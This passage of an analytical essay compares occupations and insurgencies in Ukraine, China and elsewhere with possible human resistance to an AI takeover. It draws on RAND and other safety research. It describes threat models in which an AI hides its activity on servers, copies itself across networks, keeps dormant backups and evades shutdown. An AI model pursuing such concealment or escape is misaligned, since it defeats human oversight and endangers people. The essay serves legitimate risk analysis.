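| Zaporizhzhia | Attacks continued around Berdiansk and Melitopol, and sabotage rose in 2025 | Resistance groups work more closely with Ukrainian services |
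| Donetsk | Sabotage in Mariupol in 2022, but few assassination attempts in the region | Russia and its allies have held part of it since 2014 |
| Luhansk | Assassinations continued, including at least five prominent victims since 2022 | Ukrainian agents, local rivals or Russian services could be responsible |
| Crimea | Atesh began here and later spread to other regions | Its members know Russian rule and can travel more easily |

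The killings in Luhansk count against the idea that long control ends resistance, because Russia and its allies have held much of the region for more than a decade. But if rivals carried out some of them, those killings were not acts of resistance.

Recorded sabotage may have fallen after 2022 because of surveillance, but also because Russia lost the city of Kherson, Ukraine's counteroffensive failed, and many people fled. In 2025, recorded sabotage rose even though surveillance became tighter. It might have risen more without the extra controls, so the counts can't show whether surveillance reduces sabotage.

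Secrecy is an even bigger problem. People CSIS consulted estimated that only about 20 per cent of resistance acts become public. If there were 100 acts in both 2022 and 2024, but the public learned of half of them in 2022 and only a fifth in 2024, the count would fall from 50 to 20 although resistance hadn't changed. The rise in 2025 could exaggerate any growth in resistance, because Atesh, which publicises its attacks, accounted for more than half of the incidents.

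Atesh says it has up to 2,000 agents and informants, according to Charter97's *Украинские партизаны ведут войну на истощение против Москвы* (2026), but there is no independent evidence for this number. Many of its operations are equally hard to confirm. When it claimed to have cut the power to Russian bases in Berdiansk, UNN's *Partisans disrupted the operation of Russian military facilities in Berdiansk* noted that nobody had independently confirmed the damage. Russian arrest figures are no better a measure of resistance, since they also depend on how many police are looking and whom they choose to blame.

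The evidence for 2026 is weaker still. *Analysis of Partisan Operations in Russian-Occupied Territories and Third Countries*, from the newsletter m07intelligence (2026), reported fewer assassination attempts in the first half of the year. It suggested that Russia had intensified its crackdown and that Ukraine might have withdrawn some agents. We could learn little from either explanation about how many people were quietly sending reports.

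The CSIS, Meduza and ICDS accounts are all based on McGlynn's work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Her earlier report, CSIS's *Crossing Thresholds*, relied largely on fieldwork in places Ukraine had retaken, where witnesses could speak freely, which is much harder under occupation.

### Does surveillance reduce unrest elsewhere?

The best statistical evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied police purchases of facial-recognition AI across Chinese prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces. A simple comparison would be misleading, because police buy more of this technology after unrest. The study therefore looked at weather, because local police can't control it and certain conditions make protests more likely when there is already unrest elsewhere in the country.

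They found that bad luck with the weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI. If A is the amount of police AI, measured in standard deviations above the average, then their main estimate of the weather's effect on unrest is roughly

0.92 − 0.23A.

In a prefecture with an average amount of AI, weather that was one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, it raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, a similar increase cut the effect of weather by at least half. Cameras on their own made no clear difference.

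Although the weather is random, prefectures choose whether to buy AI, and better-run ones might both buy more of it and have less unrest. Beraja and colleagues checked this by looking at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no similar effect. Still, the main estimate is only significant at the 10 per cent level, and the data on unrest come from news reports, which China censors. Because the study measures public unrest, it also can't show whether facial recognition would catch someone who secretly photographs a railway yard.

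Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, compared Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance at different times. Surveillance led to more targeted arrests and less spending on public goods. He argues that a government has to keep everyone reasonably content when it can't identify its opponents, and can spend less on the rest of the population once it can identify and arrest them.

Surveillance by machines may also cause less resentment than surveillance by people. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu 2020) reports a survey experiment with more than 500 Chinese students. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance did less damage to trust between people and to the government's legitimacy. Russia probably gets little of this benefit in occupied Ukraine, because it uses informants and physical searches as well as cameras.

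The results outside China are less clear. *A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests* (2021), which covered 125 countries from 2000 to 2019, concluded that online surveillance could raise or lower participation in risky protests. Digital repression can also backfire when everyone notices it. *Taxing dissent* (2019) reported that after Uganda taxed the use of social media, protests and riots were 47 per cent higher than in a synthetic control, a weighted combination of other places chosen to resemble Uganda before the tax. But a tax gives people a shared grievance without identifying them to the police, so this is weak evidence about surveillance.

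### Telling resisters from bystanders

Occupiers have usually struggled to tell resisters from everyone else. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson argued that modern mechanised armies do badly against insurgents partly because they learn too little about the people around them. Digital surveillance can greatly raise the share of punishment that falls on real opponents (θ in Zhukov's model), but mainly when the police already have a lead.

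In 2024 Russian officers arrested Sievil Veliyeva, a Yellow Ribbon activist in Melitopol. They had worked out where she took her photographs and then searched recordings from nearby cameras, so they didn't need to suspect her beforehand. The Kyiv Independent asked an independent investigator to test how easily such photographs could be located, and the investigator located two others from the movement's account within minutes.

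Someone who has done nothing visible is much harder to find. Suppose that 700 people in a district of 700,000 secretly help Ukraine, and that a system correctly flags nine in ten of them but wrongly flags one in a hundred of everyone else. It will flag 630 of the helpers and 6,993 other people, so only about 8 per cent of those flagged are guilty, compared with the 30 per cent assumed for the Soviet police in the earlier example. If the police instead know that one of 200 people who passed a camera took a certain photograph, the same system will flag about three people, two of them wrongly. Officers can question three people in an afternoon, but they could not question the 7,600 flagged in the whole district.

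This difference helps explain why the resistance moved from symbols to secret reports. It also means that surveillance still requires people. In an interview with Cheung (2024) in *Surveillance State*, the political scientist Minxin Pei argued that China's control depends less on facial recognition and satellite tracking than on its large organisation of human watchers. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police hired fewer new officers after buying AI, but that more of those they hired worked at desks. The technology seems to reduce the need for patrols, but officers still have to interpret the results. Russia also has to staff checkpoints, interrogations and prisons. The UN has documented 161 official and 42 unofficial detention sites for Ukrainian civilians in Russia and the occupied territories.

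The FSB still makes mistakes, too. Abibok writes that it "might get the wrong people" but always makes sure to get someone. The villagers in Zhukov's model could turn to the rebels for safety, but the resistance in occupied Ukraine has no forest camp or village where it could protect anyone. An innocent person who fears arrest can try to leave, keep quiet or start helping Ukraine in secret. Nobody has measured how many people choose each option, so we don't know how much these mistakes hurt Russia.

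## Resistance to an AI with no state outside its control

No occupier so far has controlled every government in the world. Even the Lithuanian partisans, who got almost no help from abroad, kept fighting partly because they expected the United States to go to war with the Soviet Union. If an AI controlled every government, insurgents would have no foreign power to wait for.

No AI occupation exists, so anything that past insurgencies suggest about resisting one is an argument by analogy. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems can't make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted maliciously on their own, so this judgement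 may not hold for long.

### Three kinds of takeover

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the safety report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, resistance fails by definition, so past insurgencies are only informative about cases where control can be regained. People living under an AI might not know whether they could regain control.

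The definition doesn't specify how much of the world the AI controls, which is what decides whether a sanctuary can exist:

| Takeover | What the AI controls | Sanctuary and state support | Nearest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-state | One country | Possible from any other country | Afghanistan under foreign occupation |
| Majority | Most countries | Possible from a few | Tibet, with a base only in Nepal |
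| Worldwide | Every country | None, by definition | None; Lithuania and western Ukraine after 1944 come closest |

The historical record applies best if an AI takes over a single state, because other governments could still shelter and arm the resistance. But an AI might be able to copy itself over a network into a country that did so, and that country would then risk being taken over too. The Soviet army had no such way into Pakistan when Pakistan sheltered the Afghan resistance.

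In a majority takeover, the remaining free states would have better reasons to help a resistance than the United States had in Tibet, since the AI might try to take them over next. They would also be under more pressure to refuse. Nepal closed the Tibetan camps when China wanted them gone, and a small country surrounded by AI-run neighbours might do the same to protect itself.

Even in a worldwide takeover, the AI might not have a machine in every valley, so people might still find internal refuges.

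"Occupier" is a loose term for an AI in any of these cases. It might rule by force and without consent, but it would have no home country to withdraw to. In that respect it would be more like the Taliban than like the foreign armies that fought in Afghanistan.

### Whether there would be a war at all

On the usual argument, AIs could defeat humanity without being much cleverer than people. They would need to be able to do roughly what a skilled person can do at a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first one could use the same machines to run many copies. If the system arrives around 2036, one calculation gives several hundred million copies running for a year, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could increase their numbers by earning money, renting more machines and finding ways to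 run on less computing power. If they worked together against humanity, they could eventually have more resources than people do.

The argument depends on the assumption that AIs in different companies and countries would share an aim and coordinate. It is about whether they could win and does not explain why they would try.

At first, the AIs would be the insurgents. People could still switch off data centres, so the AIs would need machines that nobody was likely to shut down. They might get them by recruiting human allies, hiding their activity on a company's servers, or making a deal with a government. A deal with a government would give them a sanctuary. That would be bad for humans, because RAND found that insurgents with willing hosts tend to do better.

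RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise, called the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which AIs are the insurgents. The participants played senior American security officials who had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The agents controlled robots and drones as well as systems such as water and power supplies. One of the officials' main needs was to find out who was responsible, because the international response depended on it.

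Some critics think this uncertainty would never go away, so the conflict would never look like a war. An AI gathering power would always have a harmless explanation, and it would go on being useful to many people. Anyone who called for drastic action would risk looking foolish if the threat turned out to be imaginary. Humanity also couldn't decide as a single group to fight. The AI could offer one government an advantage over another, or take a side in a political dispute and gain that side's protection. By the time most people agreed that it was hostile, they could no longer remove it. Colonial history supports the critics, since European empires conquered much of the world with the help of local allies.

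The revolts in Algeria and Tibet also give the critics some support, because harsh French and Chinese measures did much to start or spread them. An AI that avoided such provocation might never face an insurgency.

But staying hidden would also limit an AI. It couldn't openly seize power stations or build an army of robots, and it would have to keep doing the work people wanted from it. An AI strong enough to win at once would have little reason to wait, so a hidden takeover suggests that the AI still needs people. By the time it acted openly, it probably wouldn't. Resistance would have its best chance in any period between these stages, when people could see what was happening and the AI still depended on them. The critics could be right that this period would be very short.

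People could also lose control without an enemy. Gruetzemacher uses the term "slow capture" for a process in which institutions come to depend on AI over several years, while people lose the skills and oversight they would need to manage without it. Insurgents would have no occupier to attack, so the history of insurgency would be of little use as a guide.

### Survival and resistance

RAND has also studied whether an AI could kill everyone, which is a different question from whether people could resist it. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team hypothesised at the start that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more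 than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

The team then tested the hypothesis against nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but that engineered diseases or a deliberate release of extremely powerful greenhouse gases could plausibly kill everyone. Either would be immensely difficult for an AI, which would need to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after human society collapsed.

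If an AI can't maintain itself without people, it can't safely destroy them, and they have something to bargain with.

The spread of people across the world is weaker evidence that they could resist an AI than that they would avoid extinction. Isolated communities could survive a pandemic by avoiding all contact, but an insurgency needs to move messages, food and recruits between places. Some critics of the extinction study also argue that it underrates what an AI could do with lasting control. An AI that already ruled everyone wouldn't have to kill them all in one disaster, because it could keep searching for survivors indefinitely.

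### Measures that need a working government

Most proposals for fighting a rogue AI assume that governments are still in charge. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures with worldwide effect that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics. Producing strong pulses over an area the size of the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how well this would work, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. If the AI survived in shielded machines or backups, people would have wrecked their own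 power and communications without defeating it.

Shutting down the internet would do less direct damage, but it would still disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control. The internet has more than a thousand exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, many of them outside American control. Vermeer doubts a complete shutdown is possible and thinks a capable AI could find other routes for its traffic. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

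The third option is to send other AI programs after the rogue one. Vermeer considers this the most promising of the three but also highly speculative.

He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that planning with other countries beforehand would help. He didn't study local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, or anything that needed long negotiations with other governments. His conclusion about reliability therefore applies to sudden action by one country, and coordinated action might work better. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could use emergency shutdown systems to stop an AI designed to evade them.

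According to Gruetzemacher, an AI would need data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power to operate worldwide, though some of these might be enough for it to survive in one region. In the worst cases, governments would deliberately shut down power and production, which could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. The AI might also have hidden dormant copies of itself on ordinary devices, ready to restart when the power returned. Governments would therefore have to maintain the shutdown until they had removed the threat, and perhaps replace much of the equipment.

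France could close Algeria's borders without starving Paris, but people fighting an AI might have to cut off their own supplies to cut off the AI's. It is unclear which side could go without electricity for longer. People lived without it for most of history, but the population was far smaller.

In a worldwide takeover, no free government would be left to order any of this. Insurgents might be able to damage the same systems in a few places, but the AI could repair them, much as Russia repairs its railways in occupied Ukraine. The AI's dependence on these systems would still give people some leverage, but much less than a government that controlled the power grid would have had.

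### What could replace a sanctuary

Of the things a sanctuary gives insurgents, a place to rest is probably the easiest to replace. Remote mountains and forests sheltered the East Timorese and Ukrainian fighters, largely because searching them took so many soldiers. An AI with large numbers of drones and sensors might search the same ground with far less effort, and without having to withdraw tired soldiers. If it had few machines, or needed them elsewhere, remote country could still protect a small group.

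But remote places support few people, and the Baltic partisans lost much of their food when the farms around them changed hands. Stored supplies could replace farms for a time. A store that feeds a thousand people for one year would feed a hundred for ten years, which is close to the median length of an insurgency in RAND's data. It could keep a small group alive but couldn't support an army trying to grow. Gruetzemacher recommends more secure supplies of food and medicine because governments would be more willing to order an emergency shutdown if they knew people could live through it. The same preparations would also make survivors less dependent on an AI that controlled the shops.

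Medical care would be harder to replace than food, because medicines expire and a hospital is hard to hide.

The resistance might need to train few people in the first years, because every country has former soldiers, as Iraq did in 2003, and an AI that depended on human labour would leave many engineers and technicians in their jobs. But these people would age, and a new generation would have no safe place to learn, so the movement would probably have to stay small.

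Guevara's answer to the shortage of arms was to capture equipment. A worldwide takeover would leave many rifles available, but they may be of little use against software. Insurgents may also get little use from any of the AI's machines they capture. Gruetzemacher suggests building robots and similar systems to work only with cryptographic authorisation, so that they stay under human control. If an AI controlled the authorisation, the same protection would stop insurgents from using captured machines.

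Resistance leaders would have no safe foreign capital to work from, and that safety would be hard to replace. The resistance in occupied Ukraine relies on coordinators in free territory. Without free territory, coordinators would have to work under surveillance, or each group would have to act alone. The East Timorese resistance kept going with leaders in the mountains and later in an Indonesian prison, but it also had exiles who could speak for it abroad.

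A resistance would have many potential recruits, because almost all humans would be under occupation. No past occupier had so few people relative to the population it occupied. But the AI might have hundreds of millions of copies, and many humans would probably work for it out of fear, self-interest or a belief that it governed well. Lithuanian and Ukrainian partisans increasingly fought their own countrymen, and human resisters could likewise end up fighting other humans.

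If a single AI took over the whole world, resistance movements would have no equivalent to foreign diplomatic pressure. Foreign governments could put pressure on Indonesia over East Timor because it needed their loans, but an AI that controlled every government would not depend on outside lenders.

Human-run territory that the AI had not yet taken could provide nearly everything on this list, but perhaps not for long. If a free government ran the territory, this would be a majority takeover and the territory would be a sanctuary. If every state had fallen and the inhabitants governed themselves, the territory would be closer to one of Mao's base areas. Mao thought such bases could last only in a large country whose occupier, like Japan in China, was short of troops. An AI would have to be short of robots instead, and it might fix that shortage faster than Japan could raise soldiers.

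### A rival AI as sponsor

If no government could help, people could try to build another AI to help them. Vermeer describes a "hunter/killer AI" that would spread through computer systems and remove the rogue AI from them. It would have to be good at breaking into those systems, strong enough to win, and still under human control. He suspects that no system could be both strong enough and controllable, because an AI that has to obey limits may lose to one that doesn't.

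As long as people owned the data centres, the human side would have one advantage, because its AI could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power from scattered machines. After a worldwide takeover, the rogue would control the data centres and the humans' AI would have to steal computing power.

Vermeer also considers "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. A built-in off switch would make them safer for people, but the rogue AI might find and use it. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, thinks both kinds of program would be more useful for removing an AI after containment than for containing it, because they can't cut off its power or networks quickly.

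A rival AI might also support human insurgents because they served its own aims, much as the United States did in Tibet. The two AIs could then make peace, as Washington and Beijing did, and the humans might have no more say in it than the Tibetan guerrillas in Mustang had. Guevara's advice to treat a friendly host's territory like a hostile camp seems to apply at least as well to an AI sponsor.

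A resistance might have no rival AI to turn to for support. Some writers expect many different AIs that would struggle to conspire and could keep one another in check. Others expect the most powerful systems to be copies or variants of one model, with similar aims and strong reasons to cooperate. No past occupier could copy itself, so history can't show which view is right.

After a worldwide takeover by one AI, a rival AI would have to survive inside machines and power systems that its opponent controlled, so it would be another insurgent without a safe base. If the rival governed territory instead, insurgents there would have something like a sanctuary.

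### How such an occupation could end

Occupiers eventually left twelve of the fourteen territories examined earlier, but withdrawal is the hardest ending to imagine for an AI. Most of those occupiers had somewhere else to go and could manage without the territory. Neither would be true of an AI that ran in the world's data centres. It might withdraw in a limited sense, by leaving alone the places and people it had no use for. India does this with the Sentinelese, an isolated people on an island it claims, whose freedom depends on India continuing to want nothing from them.

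Both sides would need to trust a settlement. In Fearon and Laitin's model, a deal is possible only if fighting harms the two sides enough compared with what the loser would suffer after defeat. An AI that fought with replaceable machines might lose little by fighting, and people might expect defeat to mean extinction, both of which would make a deal harder. A deal would be easier while the AI still needed human workers, because they could stop working if it broke its promises. The deal would become less secure as the AI built robots to replace them.

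The occupier might also change from within, as Indonesia did when Suharto fell. An AI wouldn't grow old, lose an election or run short of foreign loans, but its copies or new versions might end up with different goals, or an error might disable part of the system. It is unclear how often this would happen, and the change could be for the worse. Portuguese officers turned against their government's colonial wars because they were tired of fighting them, but it is unknown whether AIs would have a similar reason to turn against an occupation.

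The remaining possibility is long survival at low strength. Falintil lasted for more than twenty years with very few fighters, until Indonesia's politics changed. If a group has a 2 per cent chance of destruction each year, its chance of lasting fifty years is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, and its chance of lasting a century is about 13 per cent. Survival would lead to freedom only if the occupier changed or failed before it found and destroyed the group.

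### A rough estimate

In RAND's data, insurgents without outside support won one case in 17, or one in 21 with the four Soviet borderland wars included. As odds, these are one win to 16 losses and one win to 20. We can multiply the odds by a factor for each way in which an AI might differ from past occupiers. The factors below are guesses, which no historical data can supply, and their only purpose is to show how far the answer could move:

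| Difference from past occupiers | Effect on the odds | Pessimistic guess | Optimistic guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| No home country to return to | Lowers | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| No public that tires of the war | Lowers | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Automated surveillance and force | Lowers | × 0.1 | × 0.5 |
| Dependence on power, chips and human labour | Raises | × 1 | × 5 |
| Conflict among AIs | Raises | × 1 | × 4 |

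The first two guesses go no lower than a half because RAND's data already reflect part of this disadvantage: many of the governments in them had no other country to withdraw to and did not answer to voters. The range for surveillance is wide because the evidence from China and occupied Ukraine concerns systems that still rely on human police, whom an AI might also replace.

The pessimistic guesses, applied to odds of one to 20, give

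(1/20) × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.00125,

or about one chance in 800. The optimistic guesses, applied to odds of one to 16, give

(1/16) × 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 5 × 4 = 0.625,

which is a probability of about 38 per cent. The highest answer is about 300 times the lowest. Taking the middle of each range (the geometric mean) gives between 2 and 3 per cent, but this looks moderate only because the guesses that raise the odds nearly cancel those that lower them. Someone with different guesses would get a different answer, and no past case could show which of them was right.

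The calculation also treats the five differences as independent, which they aren't. An AI with enough robots to watch and police everyone would probably need little human labour, so the most pessimistic guess about surveillance should be paired with the most pessimistic guess about dependence. An AI at war with another AI might need people more. The first two differences also overlap, because a public that tires of a war usually lives in the occupier's home country.

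The starting estimate is no more certain, because it rests on a single win in 17 cases. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be almost 30 per cent. RAND also counted only insurgencies that had killed at least 1,000 people. If only one attempt in ten to resist an AI ever reached that scale, the chance for a typical attempt would be about a tenth of the figures above. The insurgents in those 17 cases had no outside support, but foreign governments could still put pressure on their opponent or stop supplying it. A worldwide takeover would remove that possibility too, and no past insurgency shows how much difference that would make.

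The estimate is therefore useful mainly for showing which guesses matter, not as a probability. Surveillance and dependence have the widest ranges, and dependence is the one people could do most about before any takeover. Gruetzemacher argues that physical shutdown controls in human hands, along with better-protected infrastructure, could in some cases make regaining control extremely costly rather than impossible. An AI might also be less likely to attempt a takeover if it was less sure of winning.

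People disagree about how well such protection would work against an AI cleverer than its designers. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure from a superintelligence. It points out that effective defences would also stop a company or a rogue state from using an obedient AI to seize power. A regime that took power this way would have human rulers, who could grow old, quarrel or lose their nerve, so history would be a better guide to resisting it than to resisting an AI that ruled by itself.
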